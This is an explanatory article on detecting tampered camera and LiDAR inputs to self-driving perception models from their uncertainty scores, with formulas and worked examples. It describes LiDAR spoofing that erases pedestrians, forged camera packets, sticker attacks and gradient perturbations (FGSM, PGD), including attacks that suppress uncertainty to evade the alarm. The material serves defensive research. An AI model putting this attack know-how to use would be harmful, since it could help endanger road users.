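# Detecting Manipulated Sensor Inputs from the Uncertainty of Perception Models

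## Perception models, tampered sensors and the idea of an uncertainty alarm

Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots act on data from their sensors. Most pass this data to a perception model, a neural network that turns it into a description of the scene, such as boxes around cars and pedestrians, lane lines, or a class for each pixel. An attacker who can change the sensor data can change the description, and perhaps what the vehicle does. Sensor data that an attacker has changed is a tampered input.

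An uncertainty alarm is one proposed defence. Engineers can get a perception model to produce, along with its output, an uncertainty score: a number that should be higher when the output is less reliable. Tampering often gives the network an input unlike its training data, and the score tends to rise on such inputs. So a program that watches the score might notice an attack without any new hardware on the vehicle. The program that decides whether someone has tampered with an input is the attack detector. (The word "detector" alone would be ambiguous here, since an object detector is a perception model that outputs boxes around cars, people and other objects.)

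### One frame, from sensor to steering

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, describe how the front camera of their test car, a Kia Niro, sends frames to the computer that runs the driving software. Each frame has 1936 × 1216 pixels, with one byte per pixel. The camera splits it into 263 packets, plus one to open the frame and one to close it, and sends them uncompressed over the car's internal Ethernet network. An object detector on that computer returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "stop sign") and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes whose confidence is below a cut-off.

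Tracking software then links boxes from successive frames into one moving object, and prediction software extrapolates where that object is heading. A localization module works out the vehicle's own position. The planner uses these results to pick a path, and the controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In a car built this way, the later modules work from the perception model's description of the scene and never receive the image. Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* that errors in the description therefore pass to the later modules.

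A LiDAR sensor measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its reflection. The distance to the reflecting object is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, which the perception model receives instead of an image.

### Three places to tamper

The easiest place to tamper with a sensor's input is the scene itself, because putting a sticker on a stop sign requires no electronics and no access to the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks that hide a sign from academic perception models on four commercial car models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, car and the stand-in model used to design the sticker, 28 had no effect.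 The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although an attack that did work could work every time.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the gap. Once the commercial systems detected a sign, they kept it in memory until the car had passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign has to succeed only once. When the calculation includes this memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fall from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

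An attacker can also interfere with the signal on its way to the sensor, without changing the scene. In this attack, called spoofing, a false signal makes the sensor report something that is not there or miss something that is. Since a LiDAR infers distance from timing, a false pulse that arrives early or late puts a point nearer or farther away, as the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that finds a moving LiDAR with an infrared camera, keeps a laser aimed at it, and fires pulses far more often than the LiDAR does, so that false returns mask the real ones. They tested it on a car approaching a pedestrian who stood beside the road. The car was travelling at 60 km/h, and the attack started when it was about 110 metres away. The object detector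 missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

No driving software controlled the car in that test. To test how the attacks affect driving, Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at much lower speeds. The vehicle drove into an inflatable mock car at 5 km/h after the laser had erased it from the point cloud, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist.

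The last place an attacker can tamper is the data after capture. Peri and Wool assumed an attacker who has broken into another computer on the car's network. Their tool sends forged packets with the current frame's number slightly ahead of the genuine ones, and the receiver accepts whichever comes first. They replaced less than a tenth of the frame to insert a photograph of a stop sign, which an object detector recognised. The detector stood in for the car's response, so they did not test whether a car would brake. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes replay attacks, which need no forgery because the attacker feeds the vehicle old point clouds, such as ones recorded before the car in front slowed down.

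Some attacks do not fit neatly into one of these categories. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that earlier work on LiDAR attacks assumed an adversary outside the sensor. It instead examines malware inside the sensor, which falls somewhere between the signal and the data.

### How an error reaches the vehicle's motion

Fooling an object detector does not always cause a crash. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones to find out which attacks could lead from such an error to a crash. They drew a graph for each attack, with nodes for the attack, the errors it causes in particular components, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to pass along it. The conditions mostly concern how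 precisely the attacker controls the error, whether the error persists from frame to frame, and how close to the vehicle it appears.

An attacker can try to make a car brake hard by spoofing its LiDAR to show a ghost vehicle. Placing the ghost directly in front of the bumper is difficult because point clouds are dense within 5 metres of a modern sensor. Zhang and colleagues think it is more feasible to create a moving ghost at medium range and sustain it over many frames. The tracker then registers the ghost as a moving object, the prediction software extends its path across the victim's, and the planner brakes for the forecast collision.

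Other parts of a driving system can also stop an error. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths trajectories before prediction and may skip prediction altogether for an object that is barely moving, which would defeat one published attack that relies on the forecast path of a parked car. Sensor fusion, which combines camera, LiDAR and other data into one description, can also hinder attacks, since a camera may still detect a pedestrian whom a laser has removed from the LiDAR data. How much fusion helps is hard to know, because only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey had been tested against it.

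Small errors sometimes grow, though. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues flipped the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's history, and the car's predicted path was lost too. In another run, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fused perception model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

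The graphs rest on expert judgement and do not give probabilities. Fifteen specialists who checked them mostly approved, but only 53% were satisfied with their treatment of uncertainty. The graphs are still relevant to building an alarm, because an attack that must persist over many frames gives the attack detector many more chances to notice it than an attack that works in a single frame. These chances are not independent, since neighbouring frames look much alike.

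### Perturbations computed from the gradient

Much of the research on attack detection uses tiny changes to every pixel rather than stickers or lasers. The attacker calculates these changes from the network itself.

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct one. During training, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For each pixel this gives the direction, brighter or darker, that would make the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), moves every pixel one small step in that direction:

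$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the weights and *J* the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so no pixel changes by more than *ε*. With *ε* = 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 130 ends up at 128 or 132, a change nobody would notice. But to a first approximation, the loss rises by *ε* times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and a frame from the Kia's camera has over two million pixels.

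FGSM is quick and crude, since it computes the gradient once and then trusts it. Iterated versions take many smaller steps of size *α*, recompute the gradient after each one, and clip the result so that no pixel strays more than *ε* from where it began:

$$x_{i+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_i, y))\right)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that iteration works better than the single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which appears throughout this literature, uses the same procedure with a general rule for bringing the image back inside the permitted range. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces *y* with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

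*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes FGSM as reducing classification confidence, which is the effect an uncertainty alarm relies on. Yet in the 2014 paper, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both can be true because a growing perturbation can first make the model unsure and then make it confident in the wrong class. Suppose the model gives a stop sign a probability of 0.95. As the perturbation grows, that probability drops to about 0.5, where the model is as unsure as it can be between two classes, and may then fall to 0.03 while the probability of "speed limit" rises to 0.97. An uncertainty alarm could therefore catch an attack that stops near the halfway point but miss one that goes well past it.

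What an attacker can do depends on how much they know about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, but a black-box attacker can estimate it from repeated queries, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. The stickers in the commercial car tests were transfer attacks, which may be part of why so many of them failed.

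An attacker can know about two things, the perception model and the uncertainty alarm. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box, and warns that researchers in this field often publish defences that they have tested only against weak attackers and that stronger attackers then break.

An attacker also has to get the perturbation into the vehicle. Changing every pixel of a frame requires access to the data after capture but before the driving software uses it. Peri and Wool assumed that their attacker could alter a copy of the previous frame but could not intercept, modify and resend the current one in time. An attacker under that constraint cannot run FGSM on live video. Universal perturbations would partly solve this problem, because they are single patterns that an attacker computes in advance and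 that fool a model on most images. Results on FGSM and PGD seem best read mainly as a test of how the uncertainty score behaves under a mathematically convenient attack, and less as a forecast of what criminals will do.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Four LiDAR points from an object 70 metres away could come from a pedestrian or a post, and further training will not resolve this because the points do not contain enough information to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A model trained only on European roads may be unsure about an auto rickshaw at close range in full daylight, and training it on a few thousand labelled pictures of auto rickshaws would remove that uncertainty.

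Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty overlap in practice. Fog raises aleatoric uncertainty because it blurs the image, and epistemic uncertainty because it is rare in training data. Tampering could raise either kind. A laser that scatters points at random adds noise, while a printed patch presents a pattern that was not in the training data. A score that tracks one kind of uncertainty may therefore detect one attack well and another badly, and scoring methods differ in which kind they track.

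Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. This match is an average over a dataset, normally clean test data, so a model can be well calibrated on that data and still be badly overconfident on tampered frames, which the average didn't include.

An attack detector needs tampered inputs to score higher than clean ones, and this doesn't require calibrated scores. If a programmer halved every confidence the model produced, calibration would be ruined, but the order of the inputs from least to most suspicious would stay the same. Calibration helps with interpretation, for instance when an engineer wants a score of 0.3 to mean roughly the same thing after a software update as before it.

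### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

The attack detector raises an alarm when the uncertainty score *s*(*x*) of an input *x* exceeds a chosen threshold *τ*. The detection rate is the share of tampered inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of untampered inputs that do. Raising *τ* lowers both rates, so one is hard to interpret without the other.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose three tampered frames score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean frames score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The tampered frame scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible tampered-clean pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

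Despite the high AUROC, an engineer who tolerates no false alarms on these frames must set *τ* at 0.5, and the detector then misses one attack in three. Setting *τ* just below 0.4 catches every attack but raises one false alarm, a rate of 25%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would be impractical in a car. NIST observes that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. A camera produces so many frames that even a 1% false alarm rate means many alarms per hour.

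### What the alarm infers, and from what

Some attack detectors check for tampering where it happens. Peri and Wool tried several that look for signs of forgery in packet numbers, timestamps and image dimensions. These caught naive attackers but missed slightly more sophisticated ones. Some newer LiDARs use pulse fingerprinting, which tests whether a returning pulse matches the one the sensor sent. An uncertainty alarm instead infers tampering from the perception model's uncertainty, without inspecting the sensor, the signal or the network.

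A single uncertainty score could in principle respond to a sticker, a laser and a forged packet, as well as to attacks that nobody had thought of when the alarm was built. But it also responds to anything else that makes the model uncertain. Shafiee and colleagues list severe weather and complicated urban scenes alongside attackers as causes of false output from perception, and mention that thick fog makes up only about 0.01% of typical driving in North America. A model will therefore have been trained on little fog, so a high score in fog would correctly reflect the model's uncertainty but would be a false alarm for an attack. Zhang and colleagues think that defences can exploit the imprecision of real attacks, but only if the uncertainty that an attack induces is "separable from benign variability", which needs to be measured for each model and each attack.

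An uncertainty alarm can also fail in the opposite way, by not reacting to an attack. Peri and Wool's forged packets contained ordinary photographs of stop signs, so the object detector would be expected to be confident about them. Similarly, a replayed point cloud is real data that the sensor recorded earlier. Removal attacks are a further problem for any score attached to boxes, because if the laser erases the pedestrian, the object detector outputs no box and therefore no score.

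A score computed over the whole scene might still react to such an attack. Sato and colleagues expect the scrambled points left by their laser to be easy to spot, for example by measuring their randomness. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the injected points as statistically indistinguishable from legitimate returns at the point-cloud level. Both may be right if the pattern as a whole is odd but no single point can be shown to be false. However, randomness is a property of the data, and it may or may not make a perception model less certain.

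## Computing an uncertainty score from a model's output

The way an engineer computes an uncertainty score affects whether tampering shows up in it. The scores that need the least computation reuse numbers that the perception model produces in a single run. Others need several runs, access to the network's internal layers, or retraining.

### Scores from a single run

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1. A segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, does this for each pixel, and many object detectors do it for each box.

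Suppose there are *K* classes with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and write *p*₍₁₎ and *p*₍₂₎ for the largest and second-largest of them. Three common scores are:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k \qquad V = 1 - p_{(1)} \qquad M = 1 - \left(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\right)$$

*H*<sub>norm</sub> is the normalised entropy, which is the predictive entropy divided by log *K*, its largest possible value for *K* classes. It ranges from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of classes. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that entropy measures how peaked the probabilities are and rises as they approach an even spread. *V* is the variation ratio, the total probability that the model gives to all classes except the top one. Some papers use the same name for the share of repeated runs that disagree with the most common answer. *M* comes from the probability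 margin, the gap between the top two classes, and *M* is high when those classes nearly tie.

The clean pixel in the table below belongs to a pedestrian, and the model has three classes. The three terms of the entropy are 0.095, 0.202 and 0.078, which add up to 0.375. Dividing by log 3, about 1.099, gives 0.34.

| Pixel | Pedestrian | Road | Car | Normalised entropy | Variation ratio | Margin score |
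|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Disturbed | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 on any of these scores would flag the disturbed pixel but miss the confidently wrong one, where the model labels the pedestrian as road. The wrong pixel scores lower than the clean one, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the clean one. Switching between the three scores doesn't help, because they all summarise the same probabilities.

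These scores require one run of the network and almost no extra arithmetic. Entropy uses all the class probabilities, and the margin uses the top two. If a supplier's model returns only its top class and a confidence, the engineer can compute only the variation ratio.

### Repeated runs: Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A single run uses one set of weights. Many other sets would have fitted the training data about equally well, but they may give different predictions on inputs that the training data barely covers. Repeated-run methods collect several of these predictions and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much they differ.

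Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. The engineer runs the same input through the network *T* times, with different units off each time, and gets *T* sets of probabilities. A network that already has dropout layers usually needs no change to its training. If a network has no dropout layers, an engineer can add dropout after training. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls this variant dropout injection.

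A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), five members is a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Training time, memory and running time grow in proportion to the number of members.

Both methods produce a list of probability vectors, and the same formulas apply to either. Let *p*ₜ be the vector from run or member *t*, and let *p̄* be their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

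$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The average of the separate entropies estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it is high when each network's own prediction is spread across several labels. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights. It measures how much we would expect to learn about which weights are right from seeing the true label, so it is large when the networks disagree and zero when they agree exactly.

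Predictive entropy can't distinguish two confident networks that contradict each other from two that are both unsure, but mutual information can. Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble outputs (0.9, 0.1) over two classes and the other outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the predictive entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each member's own entropy is only 0.33 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.37 nats. If both members instead output (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is still 0.69 nats, but each member's own entropy is also 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero.

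A simpler way to measure disagreement is to take the variance of each class's probability across the runs and average it over the classes:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,k} - \bar{p}_k\right)^2$$

Researchers used this variance for some time without much theoretical justification. Smith and Gal (2018) showed in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that *K* times the variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the contradictory ensemble above, the variance is 0.16 for each class, so this approximation gives 0.32 nats, compared with the true value of 0.37.

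The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is less reliable than it looks in the formula. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) note in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that the average prediction may not approach the true probabilities even if the engineer could average perfectly over all plausible weights.

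Gillis and Trappenberg report that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data, because its thinned networks are all variations on a single solution. Its scores also depend on the dropout rate, which affects both how well the network trains and how much its outputs vary. Ensembles consist of separately trained networks, which tend to reach different solutions, and they usually outperform dropout in benchmarks on out-of-distribution inputs. The gap narrows when researchers calibrate the individual members properly. These benchmarks mostly test natural changes in the data, so they don't show which method works better against an attacker.

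### Distance to known classes

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 even when the input resembles none of the classes. An image of static may score 0.97 for "road" only because "car" and "pedestrian" fit it even worse. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) avoids this by measuring how far an input is from the classes the model was trained on.

A DUQ network turns the input into a feature vector *f*(*x*), a list of numbers from its later layers. During training it also learns a centre *e*ₖ for each class in the same space. In simplified form, the similarity to each class and the resulting score are:

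$$K_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x) - e_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \qquad u(x) = 1 - \max_k K_k(x)$$

Here *σ* sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With *σ* = 1, an input at a squared distance of 0.5 from its nearest centre has a similarity of 0.78 and a score of 0.22. If the squared distance is 8, the similarity is 0.02 and the score is 0.98. The similarities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so all of them can be low at once.

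DUQ requires only one run of the network, but the engineer must train the network for it. The training includes a penalty that keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. Without this penalty, the network could map strange inputs onto a class centre. Some similar distance-based methods estimate how densely the training data fills each part of the feature space. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the reliability of such methods varies with the network's architecture and training.

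Ledda and colleagues conclude that an attack on DUQ's prediction also lowers its uncertainty, with no additional perturbation. To change the predicted class, the attacker has to bring the features closer to the wrong centre than to the right one. If the attack continues in that direction, the distance to the wrong centre keeps shrinking, and so does the uncertainty score.

Evidential networks also need only one run. They output an amount of evidence for each class, *a*ₖ ≥ 0, instead of probabilities, and the uncertainty is *K* divided by *K* + Σ*a*ₖ, where *K* is the number of classes. With three classes and no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. With 27 units of evidence for "road" and none for the other two classes, it is 3/30, or 0.1. The network learns from its training data how much evidence to output, so it may still output a lot of evidence for a strange input. Gillis and Trappenberg list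 overconfidence far from the training data as a known weakness of the basic method.

### Positions, sizes and boxes

A perception model also outputs quantities such as the distance to a car or the position of a lane line, which have no class probabilities. To get an uncertainty for such a number, an engineer can add an output that predicts its variance. Pitropov, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-MIMO*, do this for the seven numbers that describe a box in a point cloud: three for its position, three for its size and one for its orientation. For each number except the orientation, the training loss is

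$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\lambda}(y - \mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log \sigma^2$$

where *y* is the true value, *μ* the prediction and *σ*² the predicted variance. (Orientation needs a different formula because an angle of 359° is close to 1°.) A large variance shrinks the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own. If the model misplaces a car by 2 metres, predicting a variance of 1 costs 2.0 and predicting a variance of 4 costs about 1.2, so the larger variance is better. If the error is only 0.2 metres, a variance of 1 costs 0.02 and a variance of 4 costs 0.70. The model therefore learns to predict a large variance for the kinds of input on which it tends to make large errors, without anyone labelling those inputs as difficult.

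The predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Earlier work summarised by Pitropov and colleagues found that it correlates with how far away a vehicle is and how much of it is hidden. The variance is also an output of the same network, trained on clean data, so the loss does not train it to rise when a laser has moved the points.

An ensemble of models that each predict a variance also captures epistemic uncertainty. The total variance is the mean of the members' variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part). If two members predict a car at 20 and 21 metres, each with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the aleatoric part is 0.04 square metres and the epistemic part is 0.25.

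Entropy is awkward to use for continuous outputs. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that it can be negative and changes with the units. For example, a Gaussian distribution over position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has an entropy of about −0.88 nats in metres and 3.72 nats in centimetres. Variance also depends on the units, but in a more obvious way.

Object detectors already attach a confidence *c* to each box, so 1 − *c* is the uncertainty score that takes the least computation. Pitropov and colleagues describe these confidences as inaccurate estimates of the probability of error. A low confidence is also hard to interpret, because the box may be a shadow weakly detected as a car or a real car that an attacker has nearly hidden from the detector.

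Disagreement between models may separate these two cases. *AdROD* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of other networks, to generate several object detectors, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of attack. It tested this on physical patches meant to hide an object. Among boxes with confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, those belonging to the attacked object were mostly the ones the detectors disagreed about most, while their confidence overlapped with that of ordinary false detections. The method can therefore keep a limited number of the boxes with the most disagreement and discard the rest. It relies on the patch failing to fool every generated detector at once, which *AdROD* presents as a hypothesis.

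To measure disagreement about boxes, the software must first match the boxes from different runs that describe the same object. Pitropov and colleagues accept an object only if more than half of the runs detected it, then average its boxes. This rule is reasonable for producing a clean list of objects, but it could hide an attack. If a patch erases a pedestrian from three of five runs, the merged list omits both the pedestrian and the evidence that two runs detected someone. An attack detector should therefore read the boxes before the software merges them.

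### Why tampering often raises these scores

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's top two classes tie. Near a boundary, the margin is small and the entropy is high. The networks in an ensemble have slightly different boundaries, so an input close to the boundary may fall on different sides for different members, which raises the mutual information. An attacker who makes the smallest change that flips the prediction leaves the input just past the boundary, where all of these scores indicate high uncertainty.

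However, many attacks make the model confident in the wrong class, as in the earlier stop sign example. A classifier's usual loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. At a probability of 0.40 the prediction may already be wrong and the loss is 0.92, but at 0.01 the loss is 4.61, so PGD continues for as long as its budget *ε* allows. Ledda and colleagues describe how, in attacks that promote one wrong class, the variance across runs grows while the prediction flips, then shrinks as the model becomes confident in the wrong class. This can happen even if the attacker doesn't know that an uncertainty alarm exists. Smith and Gal note that making a wrong class very likely also makes the entropy low, because probabilities add up to 1. Pushing down the true class has the same effect when there are only two classes, but with more classes the lost probability could in principle spread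 over several wrong ones and leave the entropy high.

Tampering can also raise the scores by moving the input away from the training data. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and researchers often picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of those arrangements. A perturbation may push an image off this surface into regions where training never constrained the model. Networks with different weights should extrapolate differently there, so the mutual information should rise.

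Smith and Gal illustrated this by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives a double exposure that resembles no real digit. Blending in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly level along the plausible blends but peaked along the double exposures. This suggests that mutual information would raise fewer false alarms than entropy on scenes that are merely ambiguous.

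But they also found gaps in the uncertainty of their Monte Carlo dropout network. It was confident about some plainly nonsensical images, including a meaningless shape that it classified as a 2. An ensemble of dropout networks closed some of these gaps, but not all. An attacker who searches for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong may well find such a gap.

Being far from the clean data doesn't determine the direction of the change either. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the features of attacked images may be either more or less spread out than those of clean images. Its attack detector therefore checks for a difference in either direction between the spread in a batch of inputs and that in a clean reference set. The detector classifies whole batches, which can be as small as ten inputs, and can't identify which frame someone tampered with. Harmless changes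 in the data can also trigger it.

### Comparisons of scores under attack

In some experiments, attacks clearly raised the scores. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a model that recognises landmines and unexploded ordnance. The uncertainty was 0.222 for a clean example image, and under attack it was 0.278 at *ε* = 0.001, 0.434 at 0.01 and 0.555 at 0.05. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposed attack detector for vision sensors, reports an entropy of 0.23 for its evidential classifier on clean images and consistently higher values on attacked ones, in tests that included FGSM, PGD and patches. The landmine figures are for single images, and the *AEGIS* results come from the method's developers, so both provide little evidence of how often an alarm based on these scores would work elsewhere.

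Smith and Gal ran a direct comparison on photographs of cats and dogs, with 20 dropout runs per image. The clean set included images with random noise, so that an attack detector couldn't succeed merely by noticing noise. They used the single-step attack, an iterated version, and an iterated version with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next. The AUROC values at *ε* = 5 were:

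| Attack | Entropy, single run | Entropy, 20 dropout runs | Mutual information, 20 dropout runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterated | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterated with momentum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that a random attacked image had lower entropy than a random clean one 93% of the time, so the iterated attack had made the model more confident than usual. Mutual information was the only score that did better than chance, and the paper recommended it for that reason.

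That recommendation hasn't held up. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports three errors in the code: it leaked information between images in the same batch, cropped the noisy images incorrectly, and applied the softmax function twice. The second softmax flattens the probabilities, for example from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to roughly (0.54, 0.24, 0.22), which distorts the gradient that the attack follows. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

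Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on small images, with half of each test set clean and half attacked. They discarded the most uncertain images in steps and averaged the accuracy on those that remained. On this measure, perfect detection gives 87.5%, random discarding gives 50%, and the worst case, discarding every clean image first, gives 12.5%. A Monte Carlo dropout network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 77.0% under FGSM but 22.9% under PGD. Under PGD, the network was more certain about most attacked images than about clean ones, even though the attack targeted only the prediction. Attacks that also minimise the uncertainty score do even more damage. A slower and more exact way of sampling the weights reached 63.2% under PGD on handwritten digits but 47.7% on pictures of clothing, and it is impractical for large networks.

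Those tests didn't include a deep ensemble. An ensemble might do better against an attacker who computes the perturbation on only one of its members. The perturbation could push that member far past its decision boundary, where its entropy is low, but move the others less. The others would then disagree with it, which would raise the entropy of the averaged prediction. This benefit could disappear if the attacker computed the perturbation on all the members together. Mutual information may not be the best score for an ensemble, since Schweighofer and colleagues found that purely epistemic scores have limitations on out-of-distribution inputs even without an attacker.

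Physical attacks may be easier to detect from a model's uncertainty. As a car approaches a sign with a sticker on it, the sticker's size and angle in the image change, so its effect on the model varies and the output may be uncertain on some frames. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tracked the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble's stop-sign probability during such an approach. When the sign was altered and there was also sun glare, the models disagreed widely for most of the stretch in which the car needed to detect the sign. But glare can cause uncertainty even without an attack, so an engineer couldn't tell from the standard deviation alone how much of the disagreement the attacker had caused.

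### Choosing a score

The table lists what each method demands. The run counts for dropout and ensembles are typical values from the studies above and can vary.

| Method | Runs per frame | What the engineer needs | Suitable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box confidence | 1 | The list of boxes | Boxes |
| Entropy, variation ratio, margin | 1 | Class probabilities | Classes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 20 | The network itself, with dropout layers | Any |
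| Deep ensemble | About 5 | Training data and several training runs | Any |
| DUQ | 1 | Retraining, internal features | Classes |
| Evidential network | 1 | Retraining | Classes |
| Predicted variance | 1 | Retraining with extra outputs | Positions, sizes, angles |

Computing time rules out some methods. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 20 dropout runs in sequence take 400 milliseconds, and a car at 60 km/h covers almost 7 metres in that time. Five ensemble members take 100 milliseconds, or about 1.7 metres, unless the hardware can run them in parallel. Using dropout only in the last layers takes much less computation, because the software can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones. Smith and Gal's network worked this way. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, last-layer dropout improves on a single run but provides only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

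*LiDAR-MIMO* is another compromise. It trains one network with several output heads, each on a different point cloud, then gives all the heads the same point cloud at run time and measures how much they disagree. On two LiDAR object detectors, it could run twice as fast as dropout or an ensemble, and its uncertainty estimates were of comparable quality. Pitropov and colleagues measured that quality on clean driving data in clear weather, so an engineer would still have to test the method under attack.

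The choice of method also depends on how much access the engineer has to the model. With a closed model from a supplier, the engineer sees only the outputs and can use box confidence or, if the supplier exposes the class probabilities, entropy. An engineer with access to the network's weights can also use dropout without retraining. The remaining methods require training data and the freedom to change the model.

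For positions and angles, a predicted variance is the natural choice, preferably from several models so that the score also includes their disagreement. For segmentation, entropy per pixel takes little compute, but the attack detector has to combine the pixel values into one score for the frame, and a plain average can hide a local attack. If a patch covers 2% of the image and raises the entropy there from 0.1 to 0.9, the average rises by only 0.016. Clean images also have high entropy along the edges of objects, as Ledda and colleagues note, so a single pixel with high entropy is weak evidence of an attack.

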